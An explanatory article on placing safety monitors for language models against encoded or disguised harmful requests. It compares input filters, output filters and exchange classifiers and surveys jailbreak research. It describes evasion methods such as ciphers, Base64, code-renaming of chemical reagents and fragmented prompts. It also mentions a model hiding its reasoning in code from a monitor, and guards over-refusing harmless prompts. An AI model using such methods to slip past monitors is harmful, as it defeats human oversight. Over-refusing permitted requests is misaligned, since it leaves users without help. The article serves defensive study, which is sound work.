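# Where to place a safety monitor when a model must decode a request to understand it

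## How a request's meaning can change between the prompt and the answer

A safety monitor is a program that reads some part of what a language model takes in, computes or writes, and flags or blocks harmful use. Companies that run large models place monitors at several points. An input filter reads only the user's prompt, before the model answers. An output filter reads only the answer, and an exchange classifier reads the answer together with its prompt. Other monitors read the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes at each layer, or its reasoning trace, which is the working text that some models write before answering. Many monitors are themselves language models, usually called guard models, that developers have trained or prompted to classify text as allowed or not allowed.

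A plainly worded request means the same thing wherever a monitor reads it. If someone has encoded the request, for example with a cipher, a rare language or a private vocabulary, a reader must decode it before it makes sense. Any harmful meaning is therefore visible at some points in the processing but not at others.

### One request, from text to answer

ROT13 is a code that moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so "What is the capital of Hawaii?" becomes "Jung vf gur pncvgny bs Unjnvv?" Applying it again restores the original. Internet forums have long used ROT13 to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions.

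At this point, an input filter receives the entire request but not the rule for decoding it. A keyword search finds nothing, but a filter that tries all 25 possible shifts and keeps the one that yields English recovers the question immediately. It still can't determine whether the model will decode the string, garble it, refuse it or answer it.

A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, chunks of a few characters each, before the model processes it. Common English words are often a single token, while coded words tend to break into more pieces. When Fang and Marks (2025) converted training texts to ROT13 for *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, the coded versions took up more tokens, so the researchers had to clip those versions. A monitor that counted tokens per word could flag the Hawaii prompt as unusual, but it could not detect that the prompt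 is about Hawaii.

The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes new activations for every token. Researchers can get a rough view of this process with the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to an earlier layer's activations to show which word would come out if the computation stopped there. Fang and Marks used it on a 70-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow set of examples) to write its reasoning in ROT13. The English word behind the coded one showed up best in the intermediate-to-late layers, with a peak near layer 58 of 80. Transcripts built from layer 40 scored much lower. Their model was writing coded text, while the Hawaii question asks a model to read it, so the layer numbers may not carry over, though the ordering probably does. *ALICE* (2025) describes a network that only solves substitution ciphers.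 Its layer-by-layer guesses settle frequent letters first, then common words, and form a coherent sentence only at the deepest layers.

A monitor on early-layer activations may detect little more than letters, where one on later layers could detect a question about a capital city. But failing to find a meaning in early layers is weak evidence that it is absent. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) warns that the logit lens is poorly calibrated there, because those layers were not trained for this kind of readout. It treats the lens's output as a sign that information is decodable, not as proof that the model uses it. An activation monitor also has no answer to check while the model is processing the prompt, but it can keep reading as the model answers, since the model computes activations for its own words too.

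Whether the decoded question ever appears in a reasoning trace depends on the model. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, gave GPT-4 seven-letter words in shift codes. It scored zero at most shifts when it had to answer immediately, but averaged 32% when prompted to write out each letter in turn. Models of that generation did much of the decoding in their written output. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) shows the same in o1, which reasons by default. Given a ROT13 request for help with evading the law, o1 decoded it letter by letter, restated it in plain English, checked it against company policy and refused. A monitor reading that trace would not need to decode the request. Other decoding methods leave less readable text. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), one trial prompt had the model shift a whole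 sentence by one letter at a time, so that "Fgnl urer!" became "Efmk tqdq!" and then "Delj spcp!", with "Stay here!" appearing only at the thirteenth step. Current models still vary in how well they handle such codes. Across eight of them, Chen, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Encrypted Skills Can Become New Security Exploits*, measured full recovery of a letter-shifted instruction in 15% to 84% of cases, and the models often did not act on the instruction they recovered.

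The answer, "Honolulu", comes last. An output filter sees only this harmless word and cannot tell which question it answers. If the user had asked for a coded reply, the answer would be "Ubabyhyh". A monitor can check what the user will receive only by reading the answer, but if it waits for the full answer, the user has to wait too or has already read it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that checks the answer in batches of tokens while the model is still writing.

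### Who can recover the meaning

Most catalogues of disguised requests sort them by technique. For example, *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) puts encodings and deliberate misspellings in one family and requests cut into fragments in another, called cognitive overload. Sorting them by what besides the model can undo the disguise is more useful for deciding where to put a monitor.

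Anyone can decode standard encodings such as ROT13, Morse code and Base64 (which writes any data using 64 printable characters), because their rules are public and a few lines of code can reverse them. A monitor can do this from the prompt or from the answer. Cunningham and colleagues note that Base64 in an answer is readable without the prompt.

No fixed key decodes a request in a rare language, or a bread recipe request whose words are scattered through a long document. The model must be capable enough to understand it. Reading standard encodings can also depend on the model's capability. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, tested four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. None could read Base64. All four could read text in look-alike letters from other alphabets, with scores of 0.88 to 0.98, and three read the bold mathematical alphabet perfectly while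 the fourth could not read it at all. A guard model of that size would need a separate program to decode Base64 first, even though any programmer can reverse that encoding. Strong models also lose accuracy. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly in plain form, but 49% and 32.3% when Cunningham and colleagues ran the questions through two methods that fragment the request and disguise the answer.

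Sometimes the key to a coded request is in the prompt. Suppose a user tells the model to say "apple" wherever it means "school", and then asks how to choose a good apple for a six-year-old. Anyone who hasn't seen the prompt will read the answer as advice about fruit. Models can pick up such mappings even when nobody states them. In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) swapped words in ordinary classification tasks, either consistently (every "school" becomes "apple") or at random, and compared accuracy. With twenty worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B sorted Amazon reviews correctly 72.3% of the time under consistent swaps and 64.7% under random ones. The gaps were small across the study, with a few exceptions to the pattern, but the logit lens provided further evidence that models learn the mapping. As examples accumulated, the deeper layers came to rank the substituted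 word above the original. *ICLR* (2025) reports a more striking change in the same model. After enough sequences in which familiar words traced a path over an invented grid, the model's internal representations of those words took on the shape of the grid.

In the school example, the new meaning is in the prompt and probably in the activations, but not in the answer. Cunningham and colleagues count this among the weaknesses of output filters, and it is one reason they moved to a classifier that reads both the prompt and the answer.

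When someone fine-tunes a model to read a new cipher, the key is in neither the prompt nor the answer, and only the model and whoever trained it have it. A text monitor could still try to break the code, and an activation monitor could look for the meaning after the model has decoded it. Fang and Marks's ROT13 experiment gives some support for the second option. But they caution that ROT13 maps neatly onto English and that their light fine-tuning may have left most of the model's inner workings unchanged, so a more unusual code might be harder to read from the model's activations.

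### Why safety training can miss what the model understands

In 2023, models trained to refuse harmful requests often failed to refuse encoded ones as readily as plain ones, even when they could decode them. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the standard explanation, which it calls mismatched generalisation. The models learned to read Base64 during pretraining, on a huge and varied body of text. Their later safety training used a smaller, narrower set of examples, which probably contained no Base64. They could therefore follow a request in Base64 but had not learned to refuse it, so they responded as they would to any other instruction.

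Wei and colleagues' best evidence was a comparison between model generations. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not make sense of Base64, and 91% of its replies to one set of encoded prompts were too confused to classify. GPT-4 could follow the encoding but showed fewer safeguards than it did on plain text. ROT13 was still mostly beyond GPT-4, and they guessed that GPT-5 might manage it. By this account, a more capable model understands more kinds of input that its safeguards don't cover, and scale alone will not close the gap. They also argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning that a filter must be about as sophisticated as the model it guards, because a filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot flag a harmful request written in it. The argument is persuasive for rare languages and invented vocabularies, but a weak filter with a decoding program attached would be enough for Base64.

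Wei and colleagues had no access to the models' insides or training data and called their confirmation indirect. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, looked inside three small open models and found that refusal begins with a trigger in the middle layers, which detects a signal that the content is sensitive and activates later components. When the request arrived in a substitution cipher that the model had to infer from examples, the measured signal fell by 66% in Qwen3-8B, 70% in Gemma-2-2B and 88% in Phi-4-mini. At the trigger's layer the coded prompts looked like harmless ones, and the models mostly treated them as puzzles to solve. In Phi-4-mini the signal did rise in later layers, too late for the trigger to detect it. If that rise reflected the recovered meaning, it would offer a mechanism for mismatched generalisation, but Frank leaves this open because the rise might only reflect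 the work of handling a cipher. Frank tested mainly one cipher, in models of 8 billion parameters or fewer.

Some of this no longer holds. Models in 2023 had to respond at once, which OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* gives as one cause of safety failures. If a model first writes the request out in plain English, as o1 did with the ROT13 request, its safety training can apply to familiar text. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still gives almost the same underlying diagnosis, that models have broad capabilities but their safety training uses limited data and overfits to the patterns in it. Models can now also fail by refusing harmless requests. The four models that Zhang and colleagues tested refused at least 91% of harmful requests written in look-alike letters, but they also refused between 30% and 99% of the harmless ones.

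### Misuse and misbehaviour

Everything so far concerns misuse, in which a person disguises a request for something harmful. In misbehaviour, the model itself does something that neither its developer nor its user wanted, such as deceiving the person it is talking to. Cunningham and colleagues built their system to guard against misuse by people seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Trace monitoring originated in concern about misbehaviour. When OpenAI introduced o1, its *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) proposed that the company might one day monitor the raw trace for signs of the model manipulating the user, and OpenAI kept that trace hidden from users. Fang and Marks also had in mind a model that hides its own reasoning.

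Evidence about monitoring deceptive users should be applied with care to deceptive models, and vice versa. A user who encodes a request chooses the code, and usually nothing pushes the model to conceal what it has decoded, so it is fairly natural for the trace to restate the request. A misbehaving model may produce the code itself, and its trace is then the least trustworthy place to look. A monitor that does poorly against a deceptive model could therefore still do well against a deceptive user.

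### How to score a monitor

Most monitors score each case and flag those above a decision threshold, which the operator picks. Suppose a monitor scores four harmful requests at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five harmless ones at 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The true positive rate (the share of harmful cases flagged) and the false positive rate (the share of harmless cases flagged) both depend on the threshold.

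| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. The harmful request scores higher in 17 of the 4 × 5 = 20 pairs here, so the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

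A monitor with a high AUROC can still refuse too many harmless conversations to be deployed. Nearly all of an operator's traffic is harmless, so operators set the threshold to refuse very little of it. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that the monitor would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot use. Even that rate means a thousand wrongly refused conversations in every million harmless ones. A test set with a few hundred harmless prompts is too small to measure a rate that low.

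## The view that the prompt should be screened before the model reads it

An input filter can stop a request before the model writes anything, so a blocked request produces no harmful text to leak, and the user never sees half an answer disappear. The filter needs no access to the model's weights or activations, so an operator can put the same one in front of any model, including one rented from another company. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) point out in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* that an operator can also update a separate guard without retraining the assistant. Their guard model has 0.6 billion parameters and took a median of 14.3 milliseconds per request in their tests, compared with 153 milliseconds for a guard with 8 billion, so a user would hardly notice the delay.

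The best evidence that prompt screening works comes from Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*. They disguised 417 harmful prompts with published techniques, then ran several filters on the prompts and on the models' answers. Nearly every technique was detectable by at least one filter. When the target was Llama 3.1 8B, the open model Llama Guard flagged between 56% and 99% of prompts, depending on the technique, and for eight of the nine techniques it flagged more prompts than answers. That comparison somewhat favours the prompt stage, because a model that refuses leaves no harmful answer to flag. Detection by at least one filter is also a lenient standard, since a filter that flags almost everything would meet it. Xin and colleagues conclude that filters still need a better balance between catching attacks and letting harmless prompts through.

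### From a written policy to a verdict

A guard model starts from a policy, a written definition of what the operator does not allow. In the traditional method, people label thousands of examples under that policy, and training adjusts the model until its verdicts match the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) notes that a classifier made this way is never given the policy and has to infer the rules from what the unsafe examples have in common. If the operator changes the policy, someone must relabel examples and train the classifier again.

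HiveTraceGuard-Pro illustrates the remaining steps. Oblakov and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-0.6B, on 464,092 labelled messages in Russian and English, of which 41.5% were unsafe. Where they could, they paired a harmful example with a harmless one on the same subject, which lets them measure whether the guard is simply flagging the subject. In use, the guard receives a fixed summary of the policy, then the conversation, then a line saying which message to judge. It computes a raw score for each of two possible next words, "safe" (s) and "unsafe" (u), and converts the difference into a probability:

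P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u − s))

The guard's threshold is 0.5, so it flags a message when u is 1 higher than s (a probability of 0.73) and passes it when u is 1 lower (0.27). Oblakov and colleagues searched for a better threshold on three of their test sets and arrived at 0.532, which changed the average score by less than 0.001. Moving the threshold does not help with a request that the guard cannot understand.

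### A guard that reasons over the policy

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, released in October 2025 with 20 and 120 billion parameters, take the policy as input along with the text to classify, so a developer can edit the policy and apply the new version immediately. The models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. OpenAI had developed the approach for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts.

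OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test that gave models several policies at once and counted a model as correct only if it matched the right label under all of them. The larger model's accuracy was 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the general-purpose model it was built from and 52.2% for OpenAI's Safety Reasoner. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better. Reasoning over every message is slow and expensive, so the company uses smaller classifiers to pick out the content that Safety Reasoner reviews.

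A guard that reasons could decode a request before classifying it, as o1 did with the ROT13 request. HiveTraceGuard-Pro can't reason first because its entire output is one word. gpt-oss-safeguard can, but OpenAI's report includes no test of it on encoded text. The closest test is a set of exam questions in 14 languages, which the models answered as chatbots. At the highest reasoning effort, the larger model scored 83.5% in German and 60.2% in Yoruba. Raising the effort from low to high added less than five points in Yoruba, which suggests that extra reasoning does little to make up for not knowing the language.

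Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct but discouraging evidence in *Blind, Not Weak*. They tested five guards, two of which reason before giving a verdict. The guards blocked 97.4% of harmful requests in plain text but only 43.4% of the same requests written as program code, and both reasoning guards were among the four whose block rates fell significantly. In a second experiment, the researchers put the requests into images and had another model transcribe them. Decoding the transcript, rather than just rewording it, raised block rates by 25 and 27 points for the two reasoning guards and by 26 or 27 points for the other three. The reasoning guards should have gained less if they had already been decoding the text themselves. However, one of them has 7 billion parameters, and a guard the size of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b might do better.

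### Decoding the text first

Fixed guards do very badly on ciphers. *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested two open guards, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on 100 harmful requests in each of 19 encodings. Neither guard blocked more than 2 of the 100 in any genuine cipher. The paper distinguishes two possible causes. The guard may never recover the harmful content, or it may recover it and return "safe" anyway. Training on more labelled verdicts can fix only the second problem.

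The models underlying the two guards could not decode 12 and 14 of the 19 encodings at all, respectively. The first cause is therefore likely for those encodings, although the researchers had no reliable way to measure what the guards recovered from ciphers. They found the second cause when invisible characters separated the letters of a request. In about 8 of 100 cases for Llama Guard 3 and 7 for WildGuard, the guard's activations carried the harmful content but the guard passed the request.

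One standard answer is to run a decoding program before the guard. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DecipherGuard*, built such a program for Llama Guard:

1. It tries to decode the prompt as Base64.
2. If that fails, a language detector checks for Zulu, and a translation service turns any Zulu into English.
3. Otherwise the program tries every alphabet shift and keeps the version that the detector recognises as English.

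Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned the guard on disguised requests. The combined system blocked 98.7% of harmful requests in Base64, compared with 2.6% for Llama Guard alone. For shift ciphers the rate rose from 4.8% to 84.9%, and for Zulu from 32.7% to 76.3%.

The decoders' contribution to this is harder to determine. They handle three of the ten kinds of disguise in the study. Across all ten, Llama Guard blocked 57.7% of requests alone, 76.2% with the decoders, 92.3% with fine-tuning and 94.1% with both. The decoders appear to add little to a fine-tuned guard. But the fine-tuning data contained only disguised harmful requests, all labelled unsafe and of the same ten kinds as the test. A guard could therefore score well by learning to label any Base64 text unsafe without decoding it. The system's 1.1% false positive rate does not rule this out, because all 2,000 safe prompts were in plain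 English.

Other systems decode different sets of encodings. The rule-based filter in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) handles seven, including Base64, ROT13 and the codes that web pages use for special characters. It also normalises the text, such as by replacing look-alike Cyrillic letters with Latin ones. It then checks four versions of each input, including the original, against 93 patterns. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) looks for Base64 passages, decodes them and marks them as decoded before classifying the prompt. The detector in *Recursive language models for jailbreak detection* (2026) supports only Base64.

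Normalising helps even when it is imperfect. In *Baszta* (2026), leetspeak, which swaps letters for similar-looking digits, cut the Polish safety classifier's score from 0.496 to 0.415 on a measure that combines missed harm and false alarms. A normaliser raised it to 0.471. This is close to a best case, because the normaliser reversed the same substitutions the researchers had applied.

*Blind, Not Weak* describes a decoder that needs no list. The protected model restates the request in one or two plain sentences, without answering it, and the guard then judges the restatement. If the model can understand an encoding, the guard should get a readable version. But the model now has to read the prompt before the guard can, so the input filter loses some of the speed and independence that made it attractive. The restatement also loses information. After the model restated requests written as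 code, the guards blocked only 18% to 27% of them.

The researchers therefore had the guard check the text both before and after decoding, and block the request if it flagged either version. This helped, but an attacker who could choose among eleven disguises could still succeed on 43% to 69% of the test requests, depending on the guard and model. Checking both versions also increased refusals of harmless prompts in all ten combinations of guard and model.

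### Training on transformed examples

The other standard answer is to transform some of the labelled examples and train the guard on them with their labels unchanged. Harmless examples must be transformed too, or the guard may learn to treat the transform itself as the sign of harm. The risk taxonomy in *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) pairs each kind of encoded risky request with a harmless counterpart, such as a request to decode the Base64 for "Hello World".

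Oblakov and colleagues applied eight transforms to both harmful and harmless training examples. One imitates the common mistake of typing Russian with the keyboard set to English, which turns "привет" ("hello") into "ghbdtn". They tested the finished guard on five of these transforms and three that were not used in training, but left out leetspeak, invisible characters and phonetic spelling.

| Transform in the test | Used in training | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
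|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 95.9% | 5.3% |
| Inserted symbols | Yes | 90.1% | 8.4% |
| Replaced symbols | Yes | 87.8% | 12.7% |
| Russian in Latin letters | Yes | 91.9% | 13.1% |
| Random capitals | Yes | 86.4% | 19.3% |
| Wrong keyboard layout | Yes | 87.5% | 26.2% |
| All lower case | No | 95.4% | 3.3% |
| All upper case | No | 93.0% | 17.3% |
| Informal rewriting | No | 69.3% | 10.7% |

The guard did well on two of the three transforms it had not seen, but those two change only the case of the letters, and it had trained on random capitals. The third, informal rewriting, changes the wording, and the guard missed 31% of harmful requests rewritten this way. None of the three requires decoding, so the table gives little evidence of how the guard would handle a new cipher. Neither list of transforms includes Base64, even though the guard's policy text describes hiding a request in Base64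 as a kind of attack.

An early build of the guard was trained on a version of the keyboard swap that treated a few letters differently from the version in the test. It missed 67.5% of harmful requests under that transform, while the released guard missed 12.5%. Between the two builds, the team made the two versions of the swap match and also rebalanced the training data, so the matching may not explain all of the improvement. In another comparison, leaving keyboard-swapped examples out of training raised the share of missed requests from 35.7% to 62.6%.

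For a guard this small, training on transformed examples seems to work much like a list of decoders, covering the transformations it includes and few others. Oblakov and colleagues never varied the guard's size, so a larger one might generalise better. They also added six further rounds of training data, but the guard's detection of disguised harm and its false alarms on disguised harmless text still rose and fell together.

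### What the AI Security Leaderboard recommends and measures

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) set out what the research organisation FAR.AI expects of developers. They recommend independent input and output filters that can process common encodings such as Base64 and ROT13, structured data, and text extracted from images. The filters should also take account of earlier messages, because a user can spread a harmful request over several turns. Timm and colleagues warn that obfuscation or indirect phrasing can often get past text filters, so these should be one layer among several.

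In June and July 2026 the team sent prompts to whole commercial systems and scored the replies, so the leaderboard does not test filters separately. They assembled 1,500 prompt formats from 67 building blocks, 17 of which encode the text or convert it to another medium. A format counted as a universal jailbreak if it got harmful help on at least 75% of the requests in one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

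A random search of 1,000 formats found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an estimated $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an estimated $278 each. Neither that search nor the 500 expert-designed formats produced any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The results show that a well-defended system can withstand common disguises, at least one encoding at a time, since no format used more than one. They do not show how much an input filter contributed, because the testers could not tell from outside whether a filter, the model's own training or some other layer had stopped an attack.

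### Unlisted encodings and ambiguous prompts

A list of decoders covers only the encodings its designers anticipated. Yang and colleagues say that their system's effectiveness against unseen disguises is unknown. No standard decoder exists for a private code, such as "apple" for "school", or for a cipher taught to one model by fine-tuning. An operator could refuse everything that looks encoded. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes detecting such text by counting characters per token, which takes little computation. But refusing all such text would also block harmless encoded requests, and it would miss the apple code, which looks like ordinary English. *Unread or Unenforced?* cites a theoretical result that no filter much faster than the model it protects can separate all adversarial prompts from harmless ones.

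Some prompts are ambiguous even in plain language. "Explain how a pin tumbler lock works" might lead to a description of the parts or to instructions for opening the lock without a key. An input filter has to decide whether to block the prompt before anyone can know which answer the model will give.

Xin and colleagues tested nine techniques on Llama 3.1 8B, one of which encrypted the request and supplied a function for decrypting it. This was the only technique for which Llama Guard flagged more answers (61%) than prompts (56%). OpenAI's moderation service flagged just 5% of the prompts. Llama Guard flagged the prompt, the answer or both in 80% of cases, so in 24% of cases it flagged the answer after letting the prompt through.

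## The view that the answer should be judged together with its prompt

If a user encodes a request and the model replies in plain English, a monitor that reads the reply has nothing to decode. The reply also shows how the model interpreted the request. In the earlier question about pin tumbler locks, a monitor that reads the answer can identify which kind of explanation the model gave. And since the harm lies in what the model provides, a harmful request that the model refuses needs no further blocking.

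In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) measured how well a prompt's label predicts whether the answer will be harmful. They gave 6,000 prompts to seven open models of 2 to 27 billion parameters and had another model judge each answer. The prompts' source datasets labelled 53% of them malicious, but only 3.7% of the answers were judged harmful. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful answer from at least one model, 159 did so from exactly one and 18 from all seven. An input filter that gives the same verdict whichever model it protects must therefore either block prompts that most models would handle safely or pass prompts that some would not.

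But the gap between 53% and 3.7% overstates the case. Of the 3,178 malicious prompts, 2,658 came from collections of prompt injections, which try to override a model's existing instructions and need not ask for anything harmful.

Mishra and colleagues also trained five guards on prompts with their answers, then tested them with and without the answers. Four guards were wrong in more than half of the cases they flagged when they saw only the prompt, but right in 58% to 64% when they also saw the answer. The fifth, Llama Guard, was nearly useless without the answer, but the best of the five when it saw both, with 75% of its flags correct. The test somewhat favours including the answer, because the researchers trained no guard on prompts alone. They also tested no guard on answers alone, so their results cannot show whether a monitor needs the prompt.

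### The first Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first system, which had one filter for the prompt and another for the answer. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what the system should allow and block. A language model wrote example prompts and answers for each rule, and the team varied them by translation, paraphrase and known methods of disguise. The team then fine-tuned two language models on these examples to serve as the filters.

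The output filter sees none of the prompt. After each token of the answer, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. During training, the filter's score at token t was a blend of two quantities:

p_t = (1 − ω) · s_t + ω · max(s_1, …, s_t)

Here s_t is the filter's raw estimate at that token, and the weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. After that, the score is the highest raw estimate so far, so it never falls. For example, raw estimates of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2 become scores of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.6. This matches how the filter is used, since later harmless text cannot restart an answer the system has already stopped. The team began with the raw estimates because the maximum lets the filter learn from only one token at a time, which can make training unstable.

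Sharma and colleagues tested both filters on attacks that used disguises missing from the training data, and the output filter did better on these than on the familiar ones. They suggest two reasons. Even when a disguise was new to the input filter, the answer it produced was not necessarily new to the output filter. The new disguises also tended to make the model's answers worse, which may have made those answers look more suspicious. An output filter may therefore work on an encoding that nobody anticipated, provided that the answer is readable.

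The team also measured what each filter contributed, using attacks from a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find weaknesses. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its safety training but no filters, 14% of the sampled attacks succeeded. Adding the input filter cut this to 2%, and adding the output filter cut it to 0.5%, so the output filter stopped about three-quarters of what the input filter let through. But this prototype refused roughly 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. An input filter tuned for real use would let more attacks through, leaving more for the output filter to catch.

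The designers knew that an output filter cannot interpret some answers without the prompt, so they trained the input filter to block any prompt that sets up coded communication or asks for an answer nobody could understand without the prompt. Its written instructions required it to flag every attempt to teach the model a cipher, whatever the cipher's content. This works only if the input filter detects such prompts, and it also blocks people who want to play with a harmless cipher.

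### What separate filters miss

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a successful attack from testing, in which attackers persuaded a model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings". As with "apple" for "school", the rule for translating the answer is in the prompt, although a very capable output filter might notice that the "flavorings" behave oddly. The input filter can read the rule but not the model's answer. It also can't block every prompt that renames things without blocking harmless ones, because games, riddles and fiction do this constantly.

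Cunningham and colleagues found a different weakness in the input filter. Attackers broke a harmful question into pieces and scattered them through a long, ordinary-looking text, such as a program's code. In a harmless version, a few of the program's many functions would each return a fragment of "What is the capital of Hawaii?", and the last line would ask the model to join the fragments and answer the question. An input filter would have to reconstruct the question itself. If the attacker also asks for a disguised answer, the output filter has trouble too.

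To answer, the model has to join the fragments, and it often does this in writing, which puts the question in one place for the first time. Cunningham and colleagues report that many of these attacks became detectable once the model began to respond, because the reassembled text tended to resemble the ciphers that the classifier had learned to block. So the classifier may be reacting partly to how the text looks rather than to the request it contains. If a model joined the fragments without writing them down, the monitor would have to connect the scattered prompt with the disguised answer by itself.

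### How an exchange classifier works

In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues proposed replacing the input and output filters with one exchange classifier. *FreoStream* (2026) gives a general definition of such monitors. The verdict at answer token t is a function of the prompt x and every answer token so far, f(x, y_1, …, y_t). An input filter computes only f(x), and an output filter only f(y_1, …, y_t).

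Anthropic's version works as follows:

1. The classifier scores the prompt by itself, as an input filter would, and can block it at this point.
2. If the prompt passes, the model starts to answer, and the classifier receives the new tokens in batches.
3. After each batch, the classifier scores the prompt and the answer so far as a single conversation.
4. If the score passes the threshold, the system stops the answer. Otherwise the model continues, and the classifier scores the next batch.

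The classifier reuses its stored computations on the prompt, so it does not have to process a long prompt again for every batch. In the flavouring example, the prompt might score low at step 1 because renaming ingredients is a normal request. The score could rise at step 3, when the classifier has both the renaming rule and instructions that make more sense for reagents than for flavourings.

Cunningham and colleagues did this without special training by giving their standard input classifier the answer as well. The template that Sharma and colleagues published for the 2025 input filter suggests why this worked, since the filter already had to judge whether any turn so far, from the user or the assistant, was harmful. However, before Mishra and colleagues trained their five guards, adding the answer greatly helped only Llama Guard and WildGuard, whose task already included judging answers.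 It did little for the other three.

An exchange classifier receives everything the two separate filters receive between them, but it may not use it well. Replacing two filters with one also removes a second chance to catch an attack. Cunningham and colleagues note that an operator could run an output filter alongside the exchange classifier, although they tested the classifier without one.

### Thirteen vulnerabilities against two

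They compared the two designs by red-teaming, in which people try to defeat a safeguard to test how well it works. Participants looked for a single method of getting detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The largest bounties were tens of thousands of dollars. An answer counted as a success if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as one from a model without safeguards. A method that succeeded on more than five questions was classed as a "high-risk vulnerability".

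| | Separate filters | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Model protected | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Classifier that reads the prompt | Claude Haiku 3.5 | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
| Classifier that reads the answer | A smaller internal model | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
| Red-team queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per million queries | 18.7 | 8.9 |
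| Methods that worked on all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Average time to find those methods | 27 hours | 100 hours |
| Relative computing cost | 100% | 150% |

Per query, testers found vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier about half as often as in the separate filters. This does not seem to be because the exchange classifier is stricter. The researchers set both systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, and in each system's first week of use, the exchange classifier refused 0.038% of real traffic, compared with 0.073% for the separate filters. Testers also took longer to find vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier, but they reported their own hours, and the 100-hour figure comes from one attack.

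Fifteen vulnerabilities are few for comparing two rates. Cunningham and colleagues report no significance test, so the one here is this reference's own calculation. Suppose that the two systems were equally hard to break. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries, or 24.5%, so each of the 15 vulnerabilities had a 24.5% chance of being one of its own. The number found in the exchange classifier, X, would then follow a binomial distribution with an average of 3.7, and the chance of two or fewer would be:

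P(X ≤ 2) = 0.755^15 + 15 × 0.245 × 0.755^14 + 105 × 0.245² × 0.755^13 ≈ 0.25

If the two systems were equally robust, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would therefore occur about one time in four. By the same method, the 95% confidence interval for the exchange classifier's vulnerability rate runs from about a twentieth to about twice the other system's rate. The data are compatible with anything from a very large improvement to a moderate decline. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the vulnerabilities as independent, and one skilled tester may find several related ones.

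A later system adds some support. It used two exchange classifiers, one that used little compute and read everything, and a better one that checked whatever the first flagged. Testers found five vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries. Pooling the two exchange-based systems gives seven in 795,000, and the same test then gives a probability of about 0.08. However, the later system also used newer classifiers, and the researchers had replaced four of the eight questions and changed the bounties.

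The two systems also protected different models, which makes them harder to compare. Opus 4 may have refused more attacks by itself, which would make the exchange classifier look better than it was. Or, as a more capable model, it may have followed complicated disguises better and given more useful answers, which would make the classifier look worse. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the difference matters much, because the 2025 study found that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers. The bug bounty figures also suggest this, since safety training alone lowered the success rate of the sampled attacks only from 16% to 14%, while the two filters lowered it to 0.5%. But those figures come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the two newer models may differ more in how well they resist attacks.

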